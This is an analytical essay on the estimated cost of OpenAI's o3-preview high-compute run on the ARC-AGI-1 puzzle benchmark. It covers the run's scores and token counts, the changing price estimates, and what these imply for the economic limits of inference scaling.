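# The cost of OpenAI o3's high-compute ARC-AGI run as evidence on the limits of inference scaling

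## The puzzles, the model and the question about cost

In December 2024, OpenAI gave outside testers access to an unreleased version of o3, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. They tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy but that AI systems had failed at since 2019. The model scored 87.5% by working through every puzzle 1,024 times, at an estimated cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. OpenAI released a different model under the name o3 in April 2025, so the version tested here is usually called o3-preview.

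The cost of the run started an argument that extends beyond puzzles. For years, developers had improved their models mainly by spending more on training. o3-preview belonged to a newer line of models that do better when they use more computation on each answer. If one answer to a coloured-grid puzzle costs thousands of dollars, it is fair to ask how far that approach can go.

### The puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The paper defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at new tasks. The puzzles are designed to fit that definition. Each has its own logic, so practice on old puzzles should help only a little with a new one. Solving them requires only notions that small children already have, such as objects, simple shapes and counting, and no knowledge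 of history or language.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives an example with two-by-two grids. In each pair, the first grid has one coloured cell and three empty ones, and the second has that colour in all four cells. The new grid also has one coloured cell, but in a colour and a corner that none of the pairs used. The answer is to fill the whole grid with that colour.

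Most puzzles are much harder than that. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours, and the answer must have the right size and the right colour in every cell, with no partial credit. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a study of how people do on the puzzles, found that answer grids in the harder public set average 235 cells, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The rules allow two attempts. A language model usually receives the grids as lists of digits and writes its answer the same way.

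*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 1,000 puzzles. Of these, 800 are public, with 400 easy ones for training and 400 harder ones for evaluation. Their solutions are on the open internet, where AI developers collect training text, so a good score on them may partly reflect memory. The organisers have not published the other 200. They never send 100 of these to anyone's servers, so commercial models cannot be tested on them. The remaining 100 form the semi-private set, on which o3 scored 87.5%. The organisers send these to companies like OpenAI to test models, and accept some risk of leakage. The sets also differ in difficulty. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the program that won the 2020 competition solved 39% of the public evaluation puzzles but only 17% of the semi-private ones.

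### Budgets, and what a person charges

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop in 2024, runs the benchmark and has always limited computation. Entrants in its main 2024 competition could use a single graphics chip for under twelve hours, about $10 of computing time. It set up a separate public leaderboard for commercial models, with a limit of $10,000 on each system's running costs. That is $100 per puzzle if spread over the 100 semi-private puzzles alone.

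Without a limit on compute, a method could win by searching blindly through possible rules until one fits the examples. Chollet and colleagues estimated that one existing approach would reach 85%, the target for the competition's grand prize, if it wrote and tested about 100 million small programs per puzzle. That would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. They concluded that a method can no longer be given a score without specifying its compute budget. This goes beyond the 2019 definition, which measured efficiency in experience and prior knowledge and did not mention money. ARC Prize later adopted dollars as a rough stand-in, and when it published the o3-preview results, it made cost a required part of any reported score.

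The natural comparison is with what a person would charge. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) puts this at roughly $5 per puzzle, based on having paid people to solve them. Other figures are broadly similar. LeGris and colleagues paid online workers $10 for a session of five puzzles, or $2 per puzzle tried. On the harder public set, sessions took 29 minutes on average and workers solved 64% of the puzzles within three attempts, so each solved puzzle cost about $3. For ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, the technology news site The Decoder gives about $17 per task for a panel that solved every task.

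These prices buy different levels of accuracy. A single online worker at $2 is less accurate than o3-preview was. For nearly every puzzle, at least one worker in a group of about ten found the solution, but ten workers cost $20, and the buyer would still need a way to tell which of them was right. The human price is therefore between a few dollars and perhaps $20, depending on how much reliability the buyer wants. That difference hardly matters when the model costs thousands of dollars, but it would decide the comparison if the model cost $10.

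### How a model spends money on an answer

Language models process and generate text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Developers charge by the token, so the cost of a puzzle is the number of tokens used on it multiplied by the price per token. ARC Prize uses the public list price rather than the developer's own expense, which outsiders rarely know. Processing and generating these tokens takes inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer a question, as distinct from the computation used to train it.

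One way to use more compute is to let the model reason for longer. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers more or less directly, scored 5% on the semi-private puzzles in 2024, four years after GPT-3 had scored zero. OpenAI then trained a model called o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) lists o1's results at different settings. At the lowest setting, o1 used about 7,000 tokens per puzzle, cost 43 cents per puzzle and scored 20.5%. At the highest, it used 22,000 tokens, cost $1.31 and scored 35%.

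The other way is to try the same puzzle many times. Each complete, independent try is a sample. The two-attempt rule covers the answers a system submits, so it may draft a thousand and hand in two. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, showed in 2024 how much this can do for a weak model. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes, Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and checked each program against the example pairs. The score was 43%, from the same model that got 5% when it answered directly. (Some of the gain came from careful prompting and from having the model repair its more promising programs.)

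Generating many samples only helps if something can pick out a good one. Running a program on the puzzle's examples shows whether it reproduces them, but o3-preview produced chains of reasoning in English, which can't be checked this way. OpenAI did not explain how the model chose among them. ARC Prize guessed that a second model judged them.

Longer reasoning and more samples are both forms of inference scaling. A company pays for training once, but it pays for inference with every answer. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that inference costs, unlike training costs, "can't be made up in volume." If a company spends $100 million on training, that comes to ten cents per answer over a billion answers, and one cent over ten billion. If each answer also needs $20 of inference compute, that $20 stays the same no matter how many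 answers the company provides.

### Two readings of the bill

On one reading, the o3-preview run is an early sign of a limit to inference scaling, because cost rose so much faster than performance that soon nobody will pay for further gains of this kind. If an answer takes a hundred times as much computation, either a customer has to value it a hundred times as highly or computation has to become a hundred times cheaper first. More customers do not help, because each one adds the same extra cost.

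Ord gave the best-known version of the worry in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). The essay compared about $3,000 for o3-preview with $3 for an untrained person doing the same puzzle, and argued from the shape of the performance charts that steady gains needed exponentially growing expense. It also expected prices to fall, citing an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year while computation itself gets 1.4 times cheaper. Together these reduce the cost roughly fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold over five years, so the run showed what AI might do at an ordinary price around 2030. Ord's best guess was that AI would beat the score at human-level cost in less than six years, but he still expected it to take years. This is milder than talk of a ceiling, though both worries assume that costs fall slowly compared with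 how fast inference scaling raises them.

Ord later argued that inference scaling accounts for most of the recent progress, which would make this worry a large one. Ord compared one reasoning model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the model it was probably built from, and attributed between 63% and 92% of the improvement on three mathematics and science benchmarks to longer reasoning and the rest to better use of the same number of tokens. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the pairing is itself a guess. If the pattern is general, however, much of the recent progress carries a cost that recurs each time a model is used.

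The rival interpretation is that the high cost was temporary. ARC Prize took this view on the day it published the results. It conceded that o3-preview "wouldn't quite be economical yet", even in a cheaper run with six samples per puzzle. But it expected the cost of a given level of performance to fall dramatically "over the next few months and years", and it advised readers to plan for competition with human work fairly soon. Ord (2025) reported that many people had answered the argument about o3's costs by saying that the price would quickly come down.

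*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes the mechanisms behind that expectation. Once a large model can solve a problem, its developer can train a smaller and cheaper model to imitate the reasoning. Developers can also train models to reason in fewer words, engineers find ways to produce each token with less computation, and new chips do more per dollar. These gains multiply. Epoch AI gives the example of a hypothetical system that can first do a complicated software task for $50,000. If the price falls tenfold each year, the same task costs $500 two years later. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that the charge recurs with every use and can be heavy at first, but disputes that it stays heavy.

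### What "limit" can mean

People who say inference scaling is near its limit may mean any of three things, and a run's high cost is more relevant to some of them than to others.

They may mean that the score stops rising even when the model reasons for longer or takes more samples. This does happen; according to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model's results typically level off as its thinking time increases. Cheaper computation does not help once a score has levelled off, because more computation would not raise it.

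Or they may mean an economic ceiling, the point at which further computation costs more than the added performance is worth to any buyer. Beyond that point, the score would still go up if someone paid. The ceiling rises when computation gets cheaper, and it is far higher for a task worth a million dollars than for a grid puzzle.

A shortage of chips is a separate limit from cost. The high-compute run used about 172 times as much computation as the run with six samples, so a data centre that can get through 172 puzzles with six samples each can do only about one at the high-compute setting in the same time. The technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* makes the general point that if performance relies on more inference, developers can run fewer copies of a model at once. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* makes a parallel argument about training. It argues that developers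 could not keep multiplying the computation for reasoning training by ten every few months, because it would soon reach the total computation available for training and then grow only as fast as that total, about fourfold a year. A hundred puzzles do not strain the world's supply of chips, but millions of users requesting as much computation for each task would.

The o3-preview bill is in dollars, so it bears most directly on the economic ceiling, which is also where the two readings disagree.

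### What evidence would tell the readings apart

The price at fixed capability is the lowest price at which any available model can reach a given score. The frontier cost is the cost of reaching a score when a model first achieves it. The two don't necessarily move together.

If a publicly available model matched 87.5% on the semi-private puzzles for a few dollars each within a year or two, that would be strong evidence for the introductory-price reading. It would also mean the price had fallen much faster than the factor of four a year in Ord's arithmetic. If the price instead stayed in the hundreds of dollars, or took until 2030 to fall to what a human costs, the slower view would look right.

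Even if old scores became cheap to reproduce, there could still be a ceiling, because each new capability might cost more than the last until nobody wanted to pay for the next one. The relevant comparison is with what people charge for the same work, a point that Epoch AI credits to Greenblatt. Five hundred dollars is a low price for a week of an engineer's work but far too much for a puzzle that a person would solve for five dollars. Rising costs would therefore support the idea of a ceiling only if they rose faster than the value of the tasks.

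Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest, and to be more brittle. A cheap model that matches o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1 might not match it on much else, so a fall in price on this one benchmark would be weaker evidence than a similar fall across many.

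## What the high-compute run did and scored

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested o3-preview at two compute settings that OpenAI chose. The model made 6 attempts at each puzzle in the low-compute run and 1,024 in the high-compute run. Each run covered the 100 semi-private puzzles and the 400 public evaluation puzzles.

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample | Minutes per puzzle |
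|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 56,000 | 1.3 |
| Semi-private (100) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 56,000 | 13.8 |
| Public (400) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 46,000 | not given |
| Public (400) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23,000 | not given |

The tokens per sample are simple division; the other figures are ARC Prize's. (The semi-private scores are not whole numbers because some puzzles have more than one test grid.)

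### More attempts, not longer ones

On the semi-private puzzles, the model used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle in the low-compute run and 57 million in the high-compute run. Each sample, or attempt at a puzzle, averaged about 56,000 tokens in both runs. The high-compute run therefore used its extra computation to make about 170 times as many attempts, not to reason for longer in each one. The time per puzzle rose only elevenfold, so many of the attempts ran in parallel.

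The public puzzles do not fit this pattern, because the model used half as many tokens per attempt on them in the larger run. These puzzles are easier, which might explain shorter reasoning in general, but not the difference between runs on the same puzzles. ARC Prize gives no explanation. Perhaps the token count is incomplete, or the model made fewer than 1,024 attempts at some puzzles. The semi-private figures are consistent with each other, so they are safer to use in calculations.

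The run used about 57 million tokens per puzzle, spread over 1,024 attempts. Ord calculated that each attempt was about 137 pages long and that together they came to about 43 million words, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Ord's ten-year-old child could solve a puzzle in about four minutes.

All this text raised the score by 11.8 points. Going from 6 samples to 1,024 takes about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added an average of 1.6 points. Using 170 times the computation roughly halved the share of unsolved puzzles, from 24.3% to 12.5%. The share also roughly halved on the public set, from 17.2% to 8.5%.

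The additional puzzles solved in the high-compute run took more tokens than the average puzzle. The low-compute run used about 440,000 tokens for every puzzle it solved. The high-compute run solved about twelve more and used an extra 5.7 billion tokens, or about 480 million for each additional puzzle, which is about a thousand times the low-compute figure.

These rates are rough. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), objected that 100 puzzles are too few for strong conclusions. Even if the high-compute run solved every puzzle the low-compute run had solved, plus twelve more, chance in the choice of puzzles would leave the true gain between about 5 and 18 points, or from less than 1 to about 2.5 points per doubling.

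o3-preview achieved most of its score with only six samples. At that setting, it used 15 times as many tokens as o1 at its highest setting and scored 41 points more. Increasing the number of samples about 170-fold, to roughly a thousand, added less than 12 points. Sampling alone seems unable to explain the 41-point gain. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *o3* argued that six attempts are too few to lift a model like o1 that far, even with a very good way of choosing among them. Greenblatt had sampled 2,048 programs per puzzle from GPT-4o and reached only 43%. The model itself had improved, and the large bill paid for a further gain.

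### How 1,024 attempts became an answer

OpenAI has not said how its system got from 1,024 attempts to the one or two answers it submitted.

In ARC Prize's test report, Chollet offered an explanation of how o3-preview works, which he labelled as speculation. In his account, a language model stores many small programs learned from human writing. An ordinary model retrieves one that matches the question and applies it, so it fails when a puzzle needs a new program. Chollet suggested that o3-preview builds a new program by combining pieces it already has, and that this program is the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. The system would search through many possible chains and backtrack from bad ones, while a second model rated how promising they were. Chollet compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which uses a neural network to decide which continuations of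 a game to explore further. A search of this kind would explain the tens of millions of tokens, but it might fail on unfamiliar programs if the second model rated them wrongly.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disagreed in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) that the run used a search. The total comes to about 55,000 tokens for each of the 1,024 attempts, which one model can write in a single pass, whereas part of the case for a search had been that no model of the time could write tens of millions of tokens at once. A majority vote could then pick the most common answer. OpenAI had already reported o1 results that used a vote over 64 samples, and its employees described o3 as just a model trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Mitchell also understood the samples as independent queries with the same prompt,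 followed by a vote.

Lambert's account is simpler and fits the token counts. Independent attempts should be about equally long whether there are 6 or 1,024 of them, as the samples were on the semi-private set. But a search that counted each branch as a sample could produce the same figures.

How OpenAI chose among the attempts would matter for how far the method can go. Under a vote, extra attempts help when the right answer is already the most common one but six attempts are too few to show it. If the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the puzzle right, a thousand attempts make that mistake more certain to win. A good judge could pick out a correct attempt even if it were the only one in a thousand. So if OpenAI used a vote, the score could level off even though some of the rejected attempts were correct, and a better way of choosing would raise it without more samples.

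Pfister and Jud (2025) argued in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* that ARC puzzles are a weak test because a solver can check its guesses against the examples, and so can get a high score by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations. They concluded that o3 had done this, and that the method would fail on most real problems, where trying things out has consequences, such as a drink spoiled by pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine.

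The warning about other kinds of problem is reasonable, but the claim about o3 is weaker. It rests on Chollet's conjecture, which Pfister and Jud quote to explain the token count, and it fits poorly with the low-compute run, in which the model scored 75.7% with six attempts. The model may have tried many rules within each 56,000-token chain, but OpenAI has not published the chains.

### Training on the public puzzles

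ARC Prize marked o3-preview as "tuned" on its chart. OpenAI had told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 300 of the 400 puzzles in the easier public training set. The rules allowed this, and several of the best entries in the 2024 competition had also trained on these puzzles. None of the puzzles appeared in the test, but training on them could have taught the model the format and the kinds of rule to expect. Mitchell considered this contrary to the purpose of a benchmark that should need little or no practice.

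No one outside OpenAI knows how much training on the puzzles helped. ARC Prize had not tested a version without the training, and Ord noted in April 2025 that OpenAI had not released results from one either. He thought the training could easily explain the small lead that o3-preview then appeared to have over the trend of the o1 models. A LessWrong comment, *Worse performance was due to using a worse/less adapted agency scaffold*, quotes OpenAI as calling the puzzles "just a tiny fraction of the o3 train set". Any 300 puzzles would surely be a tiny fraction of that set, but a few hundred examples may be enough to teach a format.

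Both runs used the same model, so the training can't by itself explain the difference between them, but it could have changed the baseline for both. Without it, the model might have needed many more samples to reach 87.5%, or might not have reached that score at all. The run's cost could therefore understate the cost of solving a kind of puzzle the developer hasn't trained the model on.

### The puzzles it failed

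The high-compute run failed to solve 34 of the 400 public puzzles, including many that people find easy. ARC Prize published the model's answers and asked outsiders to work out what the unsolved puzzles had in common.

One explanation is the size of the puzzles. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar, who writes as anokas, sorted the public puzzles by the total number of cells in their example grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles and poorly above about 512 cells, while o3-preview began to struggle at perhaps 4,096. Most puzzles have around 1,000 cells, so a model that can handle that size can suddenly solve most of the benchmark. Human success rates from the H-ARC study did not depend on size in this way. o3-preview did better than the average online worker on small puzzles and worse on the largest ones.

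Bober-Irizar blamed the format, which presents each grid as a list of digits. Two cells that touch vertically may be 60 tokens apart in that list, and the model has to write out as many as 1,800 tokens while keeping track of its position. In several of the failed puzzles, o3-preview clearly used the right approach but skipped a row or gave a grid of the wrong size.

Large puzzles might simply have harder rules, so Bober-Irizar also ran an experiment that changed only the size. Bober-Irizar took 39 puzzles that the small model o1-mini had solved on its first try and duplicated every row and column. o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. Some of the loss would have happened anyway, because the model does not solve the same puzzle every time. But the fall from 39 to 8 is much larger than the one Bober-Irizar found when repeating 57 puzzles that ARC Prize had recorded as solved, of which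 o1-mini solved 39. The experiment did not include o3-preview, which Bober-Irizar could not access.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, found an even stronger effect of format in the released o3. On ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same style, o3 at medium effort and without tools solved 77% when it received the grids as digits and 6% when it received them as images. They also asked the model to state the rule it had used. With digits and access to programming tools, about 28% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea, often because it referred to colours and individual cells instead of objects. For people the figure was about 8%, although a fifth of their rules were missing or unclear. A stated rule may not be the one the model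 followed, and these were not the December puzzles, but the results are a reason to be careful about treating a correct grid as proof that the model understood the puzzle as a person would.

Weaker systems solved some of the 34 puzzles. Drori, Longhitano and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning*, collected results from 16 other models and methods, which together solved nine of the 34 (26.5%). This is a best case, since a puzzle counted as solved if any one of the 16 had solved it. But it suggests that more attempts by the same model were a poor way to solve those nine, because a thousand samples from one model may all fail for the same reason, while different systems make different mistakes.

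### The retest of the released model

ARC Prize tested the released o3 within days of its launch in April 2025. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports o3's scores on the semi-private puzzles at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons before it answers. o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, o3 gave no answer to seven puzzles, which were counted as wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score only to 60%.

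At high effort the model answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. That figure is close to the December scores but not comparable with them, because the answers that came back first were more often correct and the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that models also failed at lower settings. If the missing answers counted as wrong, the score would be about 30%. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard.

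These results are far below the December scores of 75.7% and 87.5%. But the retest used a different model, so it did not repeat the December experiment. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had adapted the released o3 for chat and for reading images, and that users would not get the level of inference compute that o3-preview had used. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that the new model was smaller and that OpenAI said it had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles. Any of these changes could have lowered the score, and no test has isolated their effects. Beger and colleagues say the reasons for the gap are unknown.

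The retest varied the length of reasoning, which the December runs held roughly constant. Going from low to medium effort added 12 points. On puzzles that the model solved at both medium and high effort, it used more tokens at high effort to reach the same answers. Longer reasoning seems to have helped on some puzzles and made no difference on others, but because of the missing answers, we can't tell how much the high setting would have added overall.

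### Two points on a curve

The figure of 1.6 points per doubling is an average between two measurements and doesn't show how the score changed between them. The score may have risen by the same amount with every doubling, or most of the gain may have come in the last few. It may also have reached 87.5% at 64 samples and stayed there, in which case the same score was available for a sixteenth of the price.

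ARC Prize concluded that performance on new puzzles improves with more compute, "at least up to this level". This slightly overstates the evidence. The model scored higher with 1,024 samples than with 6, so it had not reached its limit at 6, but its score may have stopped rising before 1,024.

Extending the line to 100% is riskier still, because there is no reason to expect it to stay straight that far. If the system used a vote, the score might stop rising well before then. If the line did hold, at 1.6 points per doubling, the remaining 12.5 points would take almost eight more doublings, or roughly 240,000 samples and 13 billion tokens per puzzle. Few buyers would pay for that if it were the only way to solve the last puzzles, but the nine puzzles that other systems solved suggest that there are cheaper ways to make some of the remaining progress.

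A straight line, if there was one, would not show how the model worked either. Greenblatt had found a similar relationship between computation and accuracy with GPT-4o, and ARC Prize had noted before the o3 test that blind search also produces such curves.

The two runs used the same model and the same length of attempt, and differed only in the number of attempts, so they measure the returns to repeated sampling for one model in December 2024. A better model, or the same model with a better way of choosing among its attempts, would have a different curve of score against number of attempts. A few scores at intermediate numbers of attempts would have shown whether this curve was flattening, but ARC Prize reported none, and OpenAI never released the model for anyone else to test.

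## Why the estimated cost of the same run kept changing

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so it had no price. Every cost estimate for the high-compute run multiplies the tokens it used, about 57 million per puzzle, by the price of another OpenAI model. The token count has stayed the same since December 2024, but the price used has changed twice, moving the estimate from about $3,400 per puzzle to $34,000 and then to $4,560.

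The table applies five prices to the semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize has used three of them at different times. The two o3 rows show the estimates the same method would give at the prices of the model OpenAI later released as o3.

| Model whose price is used | Price per million output tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 samples | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (ARC Prize, December 2024) | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
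| o1-pro (ARC Prize, March 2025) | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3 at release, April 2025 | $40 | $13 | $2,280 |
| o3 after the June 2025 price cut | $8 | $2.68 | $456 |
| o3-pro (ARC Prize, December 2025) | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

(The sums treat every token as output. OpenAI charges less for the tokens a model reads, but a typical puzzle takes only a few thousand tokens to present, against 56,000 tokens per attempt, so this makes little difference.)

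### From $3,400 to $34,000 and back

In December 2024, ARC Prize gave dollar costs only for the low-compute run, at $20 per semi-private puzzle and $6,677 for all 400 public puzzles. Both figures match o1's price. ARC Prize left the high-compute run's cost blank, noting that pricing was still undecided and that the run had used roughly 172 times as much compute as the low-compute one. According to Lambert in Interconnects, ARC Prize had worked with OpenAI to get its price estimates.

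Readers made their own estimates of the cost. ARC Prize's chart included a point for the run, but on a logarithmic axis, which is hard to read precisely. The LessWrong post *o3* put the cost at $4,000 per puzzle, Lambert rounded it up to $5,000, and Ord used $3,000. The software developer Simon Willison multiplied $6,677 by 172 and got $1.15 million for the public puzzles. The token count gives about $570,000, half as much, because the model used fewer tokens per attempt on those puzzles in the larger run. Mitchell's *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* put the cost of solving "100 little puzzles" at over $1 million. At o1's price, the 100 semi-private puzzles come to $342,000, and all 500 to about $912,000.

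In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to basing its estimate on the price of o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more computation on each answer and cost ten times as much per token. Knoop told TechCrunch that o1-pro was "a closer comparison of true o3 cost" because of the amount of computation o3 used to answer, but that it was still a proxy. The estimate for the high-compute run rose to about $34,000 per puzzle, which most reports rounded to $30,000.

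The high-compute run also disappeared from the leaderboard chart. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* quotes a note beside the chart saying that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000 to run. Ord took this to mean $10,000 per puzzle, which fits what ARC Prize kept and removed. A limit on total cost would have excluded the high-compute run from the start, since it came to $342,000 even at o1's price. It would also have excluded the low-compute run, now at $20,100, which stayed on the chart.

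On 2 April 2025, Ord checked whether the price had come down, as many people had told him it would, and found that the estimate had gone up tenfold. OpenAI had not raised any price, and the run was the same. As Ord explained in the same thread, ARC Prize had noticed that its estimate was only a tenth of what OpenAI charged for o1-pro, a weaker model, and had corrected for that. Ord could fairly cite the increase to anyone who had treated the December figure as a known price, but it is very weak evidence of where prices were heading.

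The revision also shrank o3-preview's lead over o1. On the December chart, o3-preview scored clearly higher than the o1 models' trend predicted for its cost. At ten times the price, it was barely above the trend, and Ord said he was now less impressed by the step from o1 to o3. But that conclusion depended on the price of o1-pro. At the price ARC Prize uses today, the low-compute run costs $27 per puzzle, close to the original $20, and most of the lead returns.

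ARC Prize had promised another update once o3 had an official price. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 at $40 per million output tokens, but that price, like o1's, was for a different model from o3-preview. The next dated note on ARC Prize's results page is from 10 December 2025, when ARC Prize adopted the $80 price of o3-pro, a version of the released o3 that uses more computation. That produced the current figure of $4,560.

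One row of the table on that page seems not to have been updated. It lists the low-compute run on the public puzzles at $66,772, or about $600 per million tokens, which is ten times the original $6,677. At $80 per million tokens, the run would cost about $8,900, or $22 per puzzle instead of $167. The table therefore makes each public puzzle appear to cost six times as much as a semi-private one, although the model used fewer tokens on it. It also makes the larger public run appear to cost only 11 times as much as the smaller one, although it used 86 times as many tokens.

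The choice of price also determines whether the low-compute run stayed within the leaderboard's limit of $10,000 for all 500 puzzles, public and semi-private together. The run qualified at o1's price, when it came to about $8,700, but it exceeds the limit at $80 per million tokens, when it comes to about $11,600. ARC Prize still describes it as within the budget.

### Which price fits best

Pricing the run at o1-pro's rate probably counts the same computation twice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3-pro may be too smart for small talk* reports that some observers think o1-pro and o3-pro run several passes on each prompt and combine the answers. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but its prices fit the idea, since o1-pro cost ten times as much per token as o1, and o3-pro costs ten times as much as o3. OpenAI's *o3-pro* describes that model as o3 with more compute. If customers pay for the extra passes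 through a higher price per token, that price should apply only to the tokens of one pass. Knoop was right that the run used a great deal of computation per answer, but ARC Prize's count of 57 million tokens already includes all 1,024 attempts.

The same objection applies to o3-pro's current price of $80. If o3-pro runs o3 several times, using o3's own price of either $40 or $8 would avoid the double counting and put the high-compute run at $2,280 or $456 per puzzle.

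The estimate may also need to be higher, because o3-preview was reportedly larger than the o3 that OpenAI released, and a larger model costs more to run per token. Lambert at first suspected that o3-preview was built on a model two to five times as large as o1's, which would help explain the cost on ARC Prize's chart. He had not yet seen the token count, which accounts for that cost at o1's price. This match does not show that the two models were the same size, because the cost was calculated from o1's price.

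A price of $60 or $80 therefore seems more reasonable than $600, though for $80 this is partly luck, because the figure is based on a smaller model's price and a possible double charge offsets that. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the size of o3-preview or the price it would have charged for it.

### Price, expense and computation

Even a correct list price would not show what the run cost OpenAI. The list price is what a customer pays per token, while OpenAI pays for the chips, electricity and buildings that produce the token. The computation underlying both is the number of operations the chips perform. Outsiders don't know the list price, OpenAI's expense or the amount of computation for o3-preview.

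In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of the released o3 by 80%, from $40 to $8 per million output tokens (Willison, 2025). *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro*, posted on OpenAI's developer forum by edwinarbus (2025), described the cheaper o3 as the "same exact model" and credited improvements to the software that runs it. In April, ARC Prize had measured o3 at medium effort at $2.52 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2. At the June price, the same tokens from the same model would have cost about 50 cents.

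Part of that cut presumably reflected lower running costs. But OpenAI also had a reason to accept less profit, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro offered nearly the same performance at a quarter of o3's price (Neowin, 2025). Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The same problem came up in July 2026, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by about 80% three weeks after launch. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions both OpenAI's claims of greater efficiency and pressure from cheaper Chinese models. OpenAI left the price of the most powerful GPT-5.6 model unchanged.

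*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that computation for answering users, including those who pay nothing, took about 60% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and about 70% in the last months of 2025. It also cites a report that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on computation for paying users in 2025, roughly a third of the $13.1 billion or so it earned that year. If $4,560 per puzzle were the right list price and these average margins applied, each puzzle would have cost OpenAI between about $1,600 and $3,200. A premium product may have a very different margin, but ordinary margins are far too small to explain the tenfold gap between ARC Prize's first two estimates.

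A larger model performs more operations for every token. Token counts therefore measure computation well when both runs use the same model, as the two December runs did, but poorly when comparing o3-preview with o1 or any later model. Prices don't reliably indicate size either. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and $60 for o1, and could have sold a considerably larger model at o1's price and still made a profit.

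Cost also depends on how many requests a chip handles at once. A chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, and it can then use them for many requests together, which is called batching. The high-compute run should have suited batching well, since a thousand attempts at one puzzle all start from the same text. But each attempt ran to tens of thousands of tokens, and longer attempts take up more memory, so a chip can handle fewer at a time. OpenAI may also have done less to make an unreleased model efficient than it would for a product.

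When chips are scarce, a company can charge more for computation than it costs to provide and still sell all it has. The chips used for the ARC-AGI run also couldn't serve paying customers, so the run may have cost OpenAI more in lost business than in electricity and rent.

No one seems to have published an estimate of what the run cost OpenAI, but rental prices allow a rough check. Epoch AI put the cost of renting an H100, the standard AI chip of the time, at between $1.50 and $3 an hour. At $2 an hour, $34,200 per puzzle pays for 17,100 hours on one chip. The high-compute run took 13.8 minutes per puzzle, so OpenAI would have needed about 74,000 chips working on each puzzle to spend that much, close to the number in the largest AI data centres then running. Spending $4,560 per puzzle would have required about 10,000 chips, and $456 about 1,000. OpenAI may have used other chips or paid a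 different rate, but it is hard to believe that it spent $34,000 per puzzle.

To show that inference scaling has reached an economic ceiling, one would have to show that the expense of producing the answers exceeds what they are worth. A high price may put off buyers today, but a company can quickly cut it if its expense is low enough. It cannot sell below its expense for long. Futurism compared the low-compute run's $20 per puzzle with the monthly price of a ChatGPT subscription, and doubted that OpenAI could make ChatGPT much smarter without heavy losses. But losses depend on expense, and the $20 was a list price that already included whatever profit OpenAI made on o1. The separate worry about a chip shortage depends on the amount of computation, not its price.

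### What a tenfold error changes

An error in the token price doesn't change the ratio between the two runs' costs, because both used the same model, but it does change the dollar amounts. The roughly 480 million tokens used for each additional puzzle solved cost $3,800 at the lowest price in the table, $38,000 at the current one and $290,000 at the highest.

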